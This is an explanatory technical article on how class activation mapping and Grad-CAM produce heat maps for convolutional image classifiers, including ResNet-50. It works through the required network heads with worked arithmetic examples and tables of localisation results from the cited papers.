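# Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM: what they require of a network and where they fail on residual networks

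## Feature maps, classifier heads and residual blocks

Class activation mapping (CAM) and Grad-CAM help explain the output of an image classifier, a neural network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes such as "goldfish" or "steam locomotive". Each draws a heat map over the picture, with the warmest colours on the regions that contributed most to a chosen class. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced CAM for networks with a particular arrangement of final layers. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) used gradients to extend the idea to a much wider range of networks. Both techniques have been said to fail on residual networks (ResNets), a family of very deep classifiers, but whether they do depends on the network's structure, above all its final layers.

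### From pixels to a class score

All the networks discussed here are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a filter, a small grid of learned weights (often 3 by 3), across its input. At each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and sums the products, producing a new grid of numbers. The weights are the same at every position, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge in one corner of the picture responds to the same edge elsewhere.

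A layer has many filters, and each produces one channel of output. For a given image, each channel holds a grid of numbers called a feature map. A cell is one spatial position in that grid, taken across all channels, so a layer with 64 channels on a 56 by 56 grid has 3,136 cells of 64 numbers each. If the filters move two positions at a time (a "stride" of 2), the output grid has half the height and width of the input.

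Most convolutions feed into a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others unchanged: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). This nonlinearity makes depth useful, because without one a stack of convolutions would amount to a single linear operation.

The network outputs one raw number per class, called the class score or logit. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because of that division, the probability of "train" can rise just because the score for "bus" has fallen. CAM and Grad-CAM both use the class score before softmax, which the other classes' scores do not affect.

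The gradient of a class score with respect to the feature maps is a collection of slopes, one for each number in the maps. Each slope is the rate at which the score changes as that number changes and the others stay fixed. For a score s = 3a − 2b, the slopes are 3 and −2, whatever the values of a and b. If there are ReLUs between the feature maps and the score, the slopes depend on the image, because a ReLU has slope 1 where its input is positive and 0 where its input is negative. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all the slopes in one backward pass.

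### Three heads

The head is the part of the network between the last feature maps and the output. Three designs matter for what follows.

VGG-16, a widely used classifier from 2014, has a head of three fully connected layers, in which each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. For a 224 by 224 image, the convolutional part of the network produces 512 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells. The head flattens these 25,088 numbers into one list and passes it through layers with 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 outputs, with a ReLU after each of the first two. The first fully connected layer has about 103 million weights. Because each cell's value passes through two ReLUs before it reaches the class scores, no fixed weight links a cell to a class score.

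A flattened head also turns the feature maps into a list, but a single linear layer computes the class scores directly from that list. Each cell of each channel therefore has its own weight for each class. In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) put this head on two standard networks to compare explanation methods.

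The CAM head first replaces each feature map by the mean of its cells, a step with the name global average pooling (GAP), and then applies one linear layer to the means. With A_k for the feature map of channel k, w_k for the weight of that channel for the class, and b for a constant, the class score is

s = b + Σ_k w_k · mean(A_k).

If a channel on a 2 by 2 grid has a 4 in the top left cell and zeros elsewhere, its mean is 1. With global average pooling and a weight of 3, the channel adds 3 to the score, and it would add the same amount if the 4 were in any other cell. A flattened head gives each cell its own weight. If those weights are 3 and −1 in the top row and 0 and 2 in the bottom row, a 4 in the top left cell adds 12 to the score, while a 4 in the top right subtracts 4.

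*Network In Network* (2013) proposed global average pooling as a replacement for fully connected layers, not as a way to make heat maps. It argued that pooling has no weights that could overfit and that the mean of a map is less sensitive to shifts of the object. Its design had one feature map per class and fed the means directly into softmax. GoogLeNet added a linear layer between the pooling and softmax. It won the 2014 classification contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. GoogLeNet averages 1,024 maps of 7 by 7 cells, and its linear layer computes the 1,000 class scores from the 1,024 means. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014), which describes the network, says the extra layer is mainly for convenience, because it makes the network easier to adapt to other sets of labels. Replacing fully connected layers with pooling also raised accuracy by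 about 0.6%.

DenseNet, a later design in which each layer receives the outputs of the layers before it, ends the same way. *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (2016) describes global average pooling and a softmax classifier after the last group of layers. The follow-up paper, *Convolutional Networks with Dense Connectivity* (2020), specifies a 7 by 7 average pool and one fully connected layer with 1,000 outputs.

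### Residual blocks and the path through ResNet-50

He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) developed residual networks after finding that adding layers to a plain network could make it less accurate. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, their 34-layer plain network got the top answer wrong on 28.54% of ImageNet validation images, compared with 27.94% for the 18-layer one. Overfitting could not explain this, because the deeper network also had a higher error on its training images. They changed each group of layers to compute a correction that is added to its input, instead of computing a new output directly. This reduced the 34-layer network's error to 25.03%, compared with 27.88% for the 18-layer residual network.

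The group of layers, together with the addition, is a residual block:

y = ReLU(x + F(x)).

Here x is the block's input, F(x) is what the block's layers compute from it, and the skip connection is the path that carries x unchanged to the addition. The block adds x and F(x) cell by cell and channel by channel. If x is (2, 0) at one cell and F(x) is (−3, 1) there, the sum is (−1, 1), and the block's output after the ReLU is (0, 1). In ResNet-50, F consists of three convolutions: a 1 by 1 that reduces the number of channels, a 3 by 3, and another 1 by 1 that raises the number again.

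The addition only works if x and F(x) have the same shape. Where a block changes the number of channels, ResNet-50 puts a 1 by 1 convolution, which He and colleagues call a projection, on the skip connection. The block then computes y = ReLU(Wx + F(x)), where W is the projection. A block that also reduces the resolution is a downsampling block, and its projection has a stride of 2.

The table follows a 224 by 224 colour image through ResNet-50. The block names, 2a to 5c, come from *Visualizing Residual Networks* (Chu, Yang and Tadinada, 2017), a student project at Berkeley.

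| Stage | Blocks | Grid after the stage | Channels | Downsampling block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | – | 224 × 224 | 3 | – |
| First convolution, 7 × 7, stride 2 | – | 112 × 112 | 64 | – |
| Max pooling, stride 2 | – | 56 × 56 | 64 | – |
| Stage 2 | 2a–2c | 56 × 56 | 256 | none |
| Stage 3 | 3a–3d | 28 × 28 | 512 | 3a |
| Stage 4 | 4a–4f | 14 × 14 | 1,024 | 4a |
| Stage 5 | 5a–5c | 7 × 7 | 2,048 | 5a |
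| Global average pooling | – | 1 × 1 | 2,048 | – |
| Linear layer | – | – | 1,000 class scores | – |

(Max pooling keeps only the largest number in each small patch of a map.) Block 2a is easy to misclassify because it uses a projection to go from 64 channels to 256 but keeps the grid at 56 by 56. Chu and colleagues describe every projection as having a stride of 2, but the layer table in He and colleagues shows that stride only at the start of stages 3, 4 and 5.

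Within a stage, the plain skip connections give each channel some continuity, since channel 1,660 of one block feeds directly into channel 1,660 of the next. Chu and colleagues found the nine validation images that activated this channel most strongly after each block. One of the nine showed a tandem bicycle after block 5a, six did after 5b, and all nine did after 5c. They picked this example because it was striking, but four channels they chose at random in the same stage also seemed to them to sharpen from block to block. Across a stage boundary, the projection mixes all the channels, so channel 60 after block 4f has no special relation to channel 60 after block 5a.

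The last feature maps of ResNet-50 form a grid of 49 cells with 2,048 numbers in each. None of these numbers is negative, because the final block ends in a ReLU. The CAM head needs 2,048 weights per class to turn the maps into a score, whereas a head that flattened them would need 100,352.

The head and the residual blocks are separate design choices, so an argument about one does not automatically apply to the other. He and colleagues ended their plain 34-layer network, which has no skip connections, with the same global average pooling and linear layer as their residual networks. GoogLeNet also ended this way, before ResNets existed.

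### From a coarse grid to a heat map

CAM and Grad-CAM each multiply every feature map by a single channel-wide weight and add up the results. The sum is one grid with the same resolution as the feature maps, which is 7 by 7 for the last maps of ResNet-50. Grad-CAM sets negative values in this grid to zero. The usual practice, as Draelos and Carin describe it, is then to rescale the grid to values from 0 to 1, enlarge it to the size of the image, and lay it over the image as semi-transparent colour.

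Selvaraju and colleagues enlarge the map by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells, with more weight on the closer ones. A pixel halfway between the centres of two neighbouring cells with values 0.2 and 1.0 gets 0.6. On ResNet-50, this stretches each cell over a square of 32 by 32 pixels. Draelos and Carin consider the step acceptable because convolutional networks generally preserve spatial layout, so the top left cell corresponds to the top left of the image. It is harder to say how closely they correspond, because the part of the image that can affect a cell (its receptive field) is much larger than the 32 by 32 square.

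The smooth contours in the finished heatmap come from interpolation and carry no information about the network. The color of the peak is also uninformative, because rescaling sets the highest value in every map to 1. A map that peaked at 0.5 can therefore look identical to one that peaked at 50.

### Faithfulness and localisation

A heat map is faithful if it shows what the network used, and it localises well if it overlaps the labelled object. Draelos and Carin illustrate the difference with a classifier that recognises trains by the tracks. A faithful map for "train" would highlight the rails and not the locomotive. Localisation is commonly measured by intersection over union, the area that the map and the labelled object share divided by the total area they cover, and this map would score close to zero. A method that always highlighted the most prominent object would score far better,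 but it would hide the classifier's reliance on the tracks, the fault that someone inspecting the classifier most needs to find.

People draw these maps in large part to find such faults. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a version of VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 images per class from an image search engine, and it reached only 82% test accuracy. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. Men appeared in 78% of the doctor images and women in 93% of the nurse images, and after the researchers rebalanced the training set, accuracy rose to 90%. Localisation scores would not have revealed this bias, because a map of the face falls within the person's outline and so overlaps the labelled object reasonably well.

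Measuring faithfulness is harder than measuring overlap, because nobody can draw by hand the regions that a network used. Draelos and Carin conclude that only a mathematical proof for a given method and type of network can establish faithfulness, which is a stricter standard than common practice. Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness by covering patches of the image and checking whether the patches that changed the score were the ones their map marked as important. Such a test can provide evidence for or against a method, but it can't guarantee faithfulness as a proof would.

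CAM-style methods have been proved to agree on networks with the CAM head, and Draelos and Carin name ResNets as an example of such a network. To make the methods disagree on a ResNet-34, they had to remove its global average pooling and give it a flattened head. Yet Selvaraju and colleagues, who applied Grad-CAM to unmodified ResNets, reported that the maps were much less class-discriminative at earlier layers than at the last ones. Standard ResNets have the head that CAM requires, so a claim that these methods fail on them should specify what fails.

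## How class activation mapping works and why it needs average pooling and one linear layer

In a network with the CAM head, each cell of the last feature maps adds a definite amount to the class score. The network never computes these amounts separately, because it averages over the cells before it applies the weights. CAM recovers them by doing the same arithmetic in a different order, applying the weights at each cell first.

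### Swapping the two sums

Let f_k(x, y) be the value of channel k at the cell in column x and row y, and let N be the number of cells. With the mean written out and the constant b left aside, the class score from the CAM head is

s = Σ_k w_k · (1/N) Σ_{x,y} f_k(x, y).

The weight w_k is the same for every cell, so it can move inside the second sum. The order of addition makes no difference, so the two sums can then change places:

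s = (1/N) Σ_{x,y} Σ_k w_k f_k(x, y).

The inner sum now has one value for each cell. These values form the class activation map,

M(x, y) = Σ_k w_k f_k(x, y),

and their mean is the class score. Zhou and colleagues leave out the 1/N, so their map adds up to the score instead of averaging to it. This is only a constant factor, which disappears when the map is rescaled for display. They also set b to zero, because it had little or no effect on accuracy. A network that keeps b loses nothing, since b is the same for every image and belongs to no particular place.

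For example, suppose two channels on a 2 by 2 grid are A1 = [[4, 0], [0, 0]] and A2 = [[0, 0], [0, 2]], and their weights for the class are 1 and 3. The network averages each channel, which gives 1 and 0.5, and computes the score 1 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. CAM applies the weights first and gets M = [[4, 0], [0, 6]], whose mean is also 2.5. The bottom right cell contributes 1.5 to the score and the top left cell contributes 1, even though the top left has the larger activation.

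Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) point out in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* that the same swap works on the network itself. The linear layer can go before the pooling, where it becomes a 1 by 1 convolution with one output channel per class. The rearranged network gives the same scores as the original, and its last feature maps are the class activation maps for every class. CAM therefore needs no gradients and no second pass through the network.

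### Removing one condition at a time

Suppose first that the network used max pooling, which takes the largest value in each feature map instead of the mean. The score in the example would be 1 × 4 + 3 × 2 = 10. If the top right cell of channel 1 rose from 0 to 3, the score would stay at 10, because 3 is not the largest value in that channel, but the formula for M would still put a 3 in that cell. The derivation fails because a sum over channels can be swapped with a sum over cells but not with a maximum over cells. Crediting each channel's contribution to the cell where that channel peaked would still divide the score exactly, but each channel could then mark only one cell, however large the object was.

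If a network flattens its feature maps before the linear layer instead of averaging them, the order of the sums can still be swapped. But each weight then depends on the cell as well as the channel, so no single w_k multiplies a whole feature map. Draelos and Carin proved that an exact map still exists if each cell keeps its own weight.

A hidden layer with a ReLU after the pooling is a bigger problem, because the ReLU of a mean is generally not the mean of the ReLUs, so the swap fails. If the example's weighted sum passes through a hidden unit that subtracts 2 and applies a ReLU, and the unit's output is the class score, then the score is ReLU(2.5 − 2) = 0.5. Applying the same unit to each cell gives [[2, 0], [0, 4]], whose mean is 1.5.

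No other rule for dividing up the 0.5 is clearly right either. Removing channel 1 would lower the weighted sum to 1.5, and removing channel 2 would lower it to 1. Both are below 2, so the score would be zero in either case. The 0.5 depends on the two cells together, and a map that gives each cell its own share can't show that. The problem comes from the ReLU rather than the extra layer, because without the ReLU the two linear layers would be equivalent to one and CAM would still be exact.

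In *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, Karjauv (2026) trained two versions of ResNet-18 on ImageNet, one with the usual linear layer after pooling and one with a three-layer head, and applied each head to every cell separately. The three-layer head classified whole images slightly better (71.4% against 70.5%), but it gave the right class to only 16.3% of the cells that overlapped the labelled object, compared with 52.8% for the linear head. Karjauv suggests that the larger head may rely on combinations of features that come together only after pooling, because a single cell holds just part of the evidence.

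### Rebuilding AlexNet, VGG and GoogLeNet

Few of the well-known classifiers of 2015 ended in average pooling and one linear layer, as CAM requires. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, and VGG both ended in several fully connected layers. Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with a 3 by 3 convolution with 1,024 channels, followed by average pooling and one linear layer. They then continued training on ImageNet's 1.3 million training images. Training from scratch gave similar results.

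GoogLeNet already had the CAM head, but its last feature maps were only 7 by 7. Zhou and colleagues removed its later convolutional layers to get a 14 by 14 grid, and added the same new convolution. The rebuilt VGG also had a 14 by 14 grid, and the rebuilt AlexNet had a 13 by 13 grid.

They turned each map into a box by keeping the cells above 20% of the map's maximum and drawing a box around the largest connected region. A prediction counted as correct only if both the class and the box were right. The top-5 measure allows the network five guesses. The table gives error rates on the ImageNet validation set, in percent.

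| Network | Top-1 classification error, original | Top-1 classification error, rebuilt | Top-5 classification error, original | Top-5 classification error, rebuilt | Top-5 localisation error, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 42.6 | 51.1 | 19.5 | 26.3 | 52.2 |
| AlexNet with two more convolutions | – | 44.9 | – | 20.9 | 49.5 |
| VGG | 31.2 | 33.4 | 11.4 | 12.2 | 45.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.9 | 35.0 | 11.3 | 13.2 | 43.0 |

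Zhou and colleagues report that accuracy usually falls by 1–2%, which fits the top-5 errors of VGG and GoogLeNet. Top-1 accuracy fell further, by 2.2 points for VGG, 3.1 for GoogLeNet and 8.5 for AlexNet, though adding two convolutional layers recovered most of AlexNet's loss. The CAM head can't explain GoogLeNet's loss, because the original network had one too. The more likely cause is the removal of its later layers to get a finer grid. The finer grid did help with localisation, reducing GoogLeNet's top-5 localisation error from 49.3% to 43.0%.

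On the test set, the rebuilt GoogLeNet reached a top-5 localisation error of 37.1%, the best-known number from the paper. This result depended on a special rule that took a tight and a loose box from each of the two most likely classes and a loose box from the third. With the ordinary rule, the error was 42.9%. An AlexNet trained on labelled boxes had a similar error of 34.2%, but a GoogLeNet trained on them reached 26.7%. The rebuilt network's result was still remarkable because it was trained without labelled boxes. However, the result measures overlap with objects, while the claim that the map is faithful to the last step of the computation is supported by the algebra.

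Zhou and colleagues also compared average pooling with max pooling. Earlier, in *Is object localization for free?*, Oquab, Bottou and colleagues had used max pooling to find objects without labelled boxes, and reported that their network predicted the approximate locations of objects but not their extents. Zhou and colleagues argue that training with average pooling encourages the network to respond to all the distinctive parts of an object, because every weak cell lowers a channel's mean, whereas max pooling requires only one strong response.

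Their measurements also favour average pooling, but the difference is modest. A rebuilt GoogLeNet had a top-5 localisation error of 45.3% with max pooling and 43.0% with average pooling. The max-pooling version also had a top-5 classification error 0.7 points higher. Since a wrong class counts as a wrong localisation, part of the gap may come from classification errors rather than the extent of the boxes.

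### The same classifier at every cell

CAM shows where a given class's score came from. The same algebra can also show which class has the highest score at a given cell. Karjauv applied the linear layer, including b, to each cell of the last feature maps and recorded the class with the highest score. Each class's score for the whole image is exactly the average of its scores across the cells.

He reads this as multiple-instance learning, in which labels apply to bags of examples rather than to individual examples. The image is the bag, the cells are the examples, and global average pooling averages their scores. The analogy is imperfect because neighbouring cells depend on overlapping parts of the image, so they are not independent.

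Averaging can hide a small object. Suppose one cell out of 49 scores 10 for "garden spider", 40 of the other cells score 1 for "spider web", and all the remaining scores for both classes are 0. The averages are about 0.20 for "garden spider" and 0.82 for "spider web", so the network predicts "spider web" even though the cell containing the spider scored high for "garden spider".

Karjauv tested five pretrained networks on ImageNet's validation images, which come with boxes around the labelled object. ResNet-50 classified 80.3% of the images correctly. In 94.3% of images, the right class scored highest in at least one cell overlapping the object, but it did so in only 33.7% of all such cells. The network can evidently classify an image correctly when other classes score highest in most of the object's cells, as long as those wrong scores are weak or split among many classes. In 34.5% of the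 images, the right class also scored highest in some cell outside the object. That fell only to 28.7% when Karjauv covered the object, so some of these background responses came from the surroundings alone.

Karjauv also used ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because standard classifiers get them wrong. ResNet-50 classified 7.2% of these images correctly, but the correct class scored highest in at least one cell for 38.9% of them. For MaxViT, which combines convolutions with the attention layers used in transformers, the figures were 23.3% and 56.9%. Karjauv concludes that many failures on these images arise in the averaging. However, the comparison favors the per-cell predictions, because a grid of 49 cells can produce up to 49 different classes and counts as correct if any one of them is right. A user who did not know the answer would still have to work out which cell was right.

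In another experiment, Karjauv tested encoders trained without class labels on everyday scenes from the MS-COCO dataset. He kept the encoders fixed and trained a linear layer on their pooled features, with one randomly chosen label per image. With DINOv2, a vision transformer, the linear layer classified 47.7% of the images correctly, and in 93.5% it identified the labelled object in at least one of the object's cells.

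The clearest evidence comes from synthetic images. Each contained three to five geometric symbols out of 20 kinds and was labeled with one of them, chosen at random. Even a perfect network could not predict which symbol had been chosen, so its expected accuracy would be the average of 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, or 26.1%. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on 500,000 such images scored about 26%. Yet when Karjauv applied its linear layer cell by cell, 94% of the cells that overlapped a symbol were assigned the class of a symbol that was there. The network had learned to recognize and locate the symbols, even though the labels gave no positions and left out most of the symbols in each image.

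### What softmax leaves undetermined

CAM divides the class score exactly among the locations in the last feature maps, but the network's final output is the softmax probabilities, which depend only on the differences between class scores. Adding 5 to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Different sets of weights can therefore produce the same classifier. Adding the same amount v_k to channel k's weight for every class raises each class score by Σ_k v_k · mean(A_k). This increase is the same for all classes, so the probabilities do not change. However, each map changes by Σ_k v_k f_k(x, y), which differs from cell to cell. Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, work through the single-channel case and note that the change can turn a positive contribution into a negative one.

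Adding a second class to the earlier example shows this. Class P keeps the weights 1 and 3, and class Q has the weights 0 and 1.

| Change to channel 1's weight in both classes | Map for P | Map for Q | Scores of P and Q | Probability of P | Map for P minus map for Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | [[4, 0], [0, 6]] | [[0, 0], [0, 2]] | 2.5 and 0.5 | 0.88 | [[4, 0], [0, 4]] |
| Add 4 | [[20, 0], [0, 6]] | [[16, 0], [0, 2]] | 6.5 and 4.5 | 0.88 | [[4, 0], [0, 4]] |
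| Subtract 2 | [[−4, 0], [0, 6]] | [[−8, 0], [0, 2]] | 0.5 and −1.5 | 0.88 | [[4, 0], [0, 4]] |

The three networks give the same probabilities for every image. The cell with the highest value for P is the bottom right in the first network and the top left in the second. In the third, the top left cell has a negative value for P, so a heat map that sets negative values to zero would not show it.

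Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, state the ambiguity in its most general form, which is that the same grid of numbers, with any values, can be added to every class's map without changing the prediction. Their solution, shown in the last column of the table, is to subtract one class's map from another's, which cancels whatever the two have in common. The differences between one class's map and all the others determine that class's probability. Here the mean of the difference is 2, so the probability is 1/(1 + e^−2), or 0.88.

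How much this matters in practice depends on which of the equivalent sets of weights training arrives at. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) shows that the choice is predictable. Raising a channel's weights for all classes by the same amount does not affect the training loss, so the gradient has no component in that direction, and the sum of those weights over the classes stays at its starting value. Weight decay, which is commonly added to training and shrinks all weights a little at each step, makes the sum fall exponentially towards zero. Kunin and colleagues tracked these sums in the last layer of a VGG-16 over 100 passes through the training data, and the sums followed the predicted curves almost exactly.

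Initial weights are normally random numbers centred on zero, so a channel's average weight over 1,000 classes starts small and, with weight decay, gets smaller. If that average is zero for every channel, the average of all the class maps is zero too. Subtracting the mean of the other 999 maps from one map then only multiplies it by 1,000/999, a factor that rescaling removes.

In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) computed Grad-CAM maps for 5,000 ImageNet images on four pretrained networks, including ResNet-50, where Grad-CAM and CAM coincide at the last layer. As this reasoning predicts, the maps changed little when they used the class score minus the mean of the other scores instead of the class score alone, with a mean squared error of less than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone could exploit the ambiguity to manipulate a network's maps without changing its predictions,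 but it does little harm in networks trained in the ordinary way.

In practice, maps for competing classes often highlight the same things. Rosenfeld and Ullman (2016), in *Visual Concept Recognition and Localization via Iterative Introspection*, drew a square window around the peak of the map for the true class and another around the peak for the highest-scoring wrong class. On photographs of 40 human actions, the two windows had an average intersection over union of 0.638. The maps for "writing on a book" highlighted hands and books, including in pictures of people reading or cutting vegetables. Such a map shows what raised the score for writing, but a difference map better shows why the network chose writing over reading.

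### Changing the network to get a better map

Oh and Noh propose to avoid softmax when drawing the map. They freeze the trained network, add a copy of its head with fresh weights, and train the copy to predict separately whether each class is present. Adding a constant to all the scores would change these predictions, so the ambiguity disappears. They still use the original head to classify the image, but draw the map from the new head, using only its positive weights.

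To evaluate the maps, Oh and Noh multiplied each image by its map and measured how far the network's confidence dropped. A small drop suggests that the map kept the parts that mattered. For CAM on ResNet-50, the average drop shrank from 44.2% to 13.9% on a set of bird photographs and from 48.9% to 3.8% on a set of cars. For CAM on VGG-16, the average drop shrank on the birds but grew from 31.5% to 43.6% on the cars.

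These gains are hard to credit to removing the softmax ambiguity, which seems to be small in trained networks anyway. The method also retrains the weights and discards the negative ones, and either change could make a map broader or cleaner. A more basic objection is that the new map shows what the new head uses, which may not be what the original head used to make its prediction.

Kim and colleagues go further and redesign the end of the network, because they argue that CAM's final values correspond to nothing in the network's computation. After the usual clipping and rescaling, the values no longer add up to the output. Clipping sets a cell with a negative contribution to zero, as if it had no effect, although removing it would raise the score. Rescaling the values to run from 0 to 1 cancels a constant added to every cell, but not a change that varies from cell to cell, like those in the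 table above.

Their replacement, class activation latent mapping (CALM), treats the location of the decisive cue as an unknown that the network must estimate. One branch gives each cell a probability of being that location, and another gives each cell its own class probabilities. For each class, the network multiplies the two probabilities at each cell and adds up the products. For example, if two cells have location probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and "crow" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the products are 0.63 and 0.06, and the image's probability for "crow" is 0.69. The products form a heat map that adds up to the network's output, and each is the probability that the cue is at that cell and the class is "crow".

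Kim and colleagues compared the maps on 191 pairs of bird species that differ in at most three body parts. They subtracted one species' map from the other's and checked how well the result picked out the parts that differ. CAM had an average precision of 29.6%. CALM scored 34.3% with one training method and 27.3% with another, so CALM's design alone did not guarantee an improvement. The test assumes that a network tells two species apart by the parts listed in a bird guide, which makes it closer to a test of localisation than of faithfulness.

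CALM's main drawback is lower accuracy. On ImageNet, it classified 70.4% or 70.6% of images correctly, depending on the training method, compared with 74.5% for the ordinary ResNet-50. Kim and colleagues attribute the loss to the simplicity of the last step, which requires the earlier layers to do more. CALM also has to be trained as its own network, so it can't be used to explain the predictions of a ResNet already in use.

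## How Grad-CAM uses gradients in place of the classifier's weights

CAM needs a fixed weight for each feature map, which most heads don't have. Grad-CAM derives a substitute from the gradient of the class score. A feature map gets a large weight if small increases in its cells would raise the score a lot, and a negative weight if they would lower it. Grad-CAM does this without changing the network. The substitute equals CAM's weight up to a constant factor when the network has a CAM head, and is an approximation otherwise.

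### The steps

Grad-CAM begins with the choice of an output and a layer. The output is usually a class score before softmax, but Selvaraju and colleagues point out that any differentiable output will do, such as a word in a caption. The layer is usually the last convolutional one. Its feature maps respond to things like object parts and still have a spatial layout, which the fully connected layers after it discard. The method then works as follows:

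1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps f_k of the chosen layer.
2. Backpropagate from the chosen score s to that layer. This gives a slope g_k(x, y) for every cell of every channel.
3. Average the slopes over the N cells of each feature map to get its weight, α_k = (1/N) Σ_{x,y} g_k(x, y).
4. Add up the weighted feature maps and set negative values to zero: L(x, y) = ReLU(Σ_k α_k f_k(x, y)).
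5. Enlarge L to the size of the image.

Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, while a method that covers patches of the image one at a time needs a new forward pass for every patch.

The ReLU in step 4 keeps only the cells whose features raise the score. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that the cells with negative values probably belong to other classes. Reversing the sign of every weight makes the ReLU keep those cells instead. They call the result a counterfactual explanation, because removing the regions it marks should make the network more confident in the class.

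### Why the weights match CAM's on a CAM head

Raising one cell of channel k by a small amount h raises the channel's mean by h/N and, because a CAM head multiplies that mean by w_k, the score by w_k h/N. The slope is therefore w_k/N at every cell, whatever the image. Averaging N equal numbers changes nothing, so α_k = w_k/N, and the weighted sum is

Σ_k α_k f_k(x, y) = M(x, y)/N,

where M is the class activation map. Rescaling for display removes the factor 1/N. The only remaining difference is the ReLU, which people commonly apply to CAM as well.

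In the earlier 2 by 2 example, the two channels had weights of 1 and 3. The slopes are 0.25 in every cell of channel 1 and 0.75 in every cell of channel 2. Grad-CAM's map is

0.25 × [[4, 0], [0, 0]] + 0.75 × [[0, 0], [0, 2]] = [[1, 0], [0, 1.5]],

which is CAM's map, [[4, 0], [0, 6]], divided by four. Its values add up to 2.5, the class score, so each one is that cell's contribution.

Consistent with the algebra, Selvaraju and colleagues found that CAM and Grad-CAM both had localisation errors of 60.09% for top-1 and 49.34% for top-5 on the standard GoogLeNet, which has a CAM head.

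### Heads with hidden layers

In VGG-16, max pooling and three fully connected layers lie between the last convolutional layer and the class scores. Selvaraju and colleagues describe backpropagation through these layers as multiplying their weight matrices together with the slopes of the ReLUs between them. Each slope is 1 or 0, depending on the image. The product acts like the weights of a single linear layer in place of the whole head, but it changes from image to image because different ReLUs are active, whereas CAM's weights are the same for every image.

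Selvaraju and colleagues therefore say that α_k represents a "partial linearization" of the network downstream from the feature maps. It is partial because it leaves out the convolutions that produced those maps.

In the earlier example, a hidden unit subtracts 2 from the weighted sum of 2.5 to give a score of 0.5. The unit is on and has a slope of 1, so the gradients are still 0.25 and 0.75 and the map is still [[1, 0], [0, 1.5]]. The map's values add up to 2.5, five times the score, because subtracting a constant doesn't change the gradients.

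The slopes predict the effect of small changes. If the top left activation falls from 4 to 3.6, the score falls from 0.5 to 0.4, as a slope of 0.25 implies. If the activation falls to 0, the map implies a loss of 1, but the score falls by only 0.5 because the unit switches off on the way. The map can divide up the score with a CAM head because the slopes then hold for changes of any size. With a hidden layer, the map shows how sensitive the score is near the current image, multiplied by the activations.

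Later methods try to rely less on the slopes at a single point. According to the review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), Integrated Grad-CAM accumulates Grad-CAM-style scores along a path of inputs. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) adds a correction from second derivatives, which measure how the slopes change. In a head built from linear layers and ReLUs, however, the second derivatives of a class score are zero wherever they exist, so the correction can make a difference only for an output with curvature, such as a softmax probability.

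The averaging in step 3 is a separate approximation, because with VGG's head the slopes differ from cell to cell and a single α_k loses those differences.

### Localisation on VGG-16 without retraining

Selvaraju and colleagues downloaded a trained VGG-16 and used it unchanged rather than rebuilding it. They took the 14-by-14 feature maps from its last convolutional layer and drew boxes as Zhou and colleagues had, but with a threshold of 15% of the map's maximum. The table gives error rates on the ImageNet validation set, in percent. Contrastive marginal winning probability (c-MWP) is an earlier method that traces a class back through the network as a series of probabilities.

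| Method | Network | Top-1 localisation error | Top-5 localisation error | Top-1 classification error | Top-5 classification error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Original VGG-16 | 56.51 | 46.41 | 30.38 | 10.89 |
| CAM | Rebuilt VGG-16 | 57.20 | 45.14 | 33.40 | 12.20 |
| Gradient at the pixels | Original VGG-16 | 61.12 | 51.46 | 30.38 | 10.89 |
| c-MWP | Original VGG-16 | 70.92 | 63.04 | 30.38 | 10.89 |

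Grad-CAM scores slightly higher than CAM on the top-1 measure and slightly lower on top-5. Its top-1 lead comes from the better classifier, because a wrong class counts as a wrong localisation and the original VGG-16, which Grad-CAM uses, gets more classes right than CAM's modified version. Among images with a correct top-1 class, Grad-CAM's box was right in about 62% and CAM's in about 64%. For top-5, the shares were about 60% and 62%.

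CAM also had a lower localisation error than Grad-CAM on AlexNet. Selvaraju and colleagues report a top-5 localisation error of 56.6% for Grad-CAM on the original network, while Zhou and colleagues report 52.2% for CAM on their rebuilt version, even though rebuilding had made the network a worse classifier.

Grad-CAM is useful because it can explain an existing classifier without rebuilding it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for medical images, describes Grad-CAM's main advantage as working with existing networks without changes while adding little computation.

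Selvaraju and colleagues also measured the effect of changing one step of the method at a time. For these tests, they used a single crop of each image instead of ten, so the unmodified method has a higher error than in the table above.

| Change to Grad-CAM on VGG-16 | Top-1 localisation error (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 59.65 |
| No ReLU on the final map | 74.98 |
| Absolute value of every slope | 58.19 |
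| Largest slope in each feature map instead of the mean | 59.96 |
| Backward pass keeps only positive gradients | 83.95 |
| Backward pass keeps only positive gradients at active units | 59.14 |

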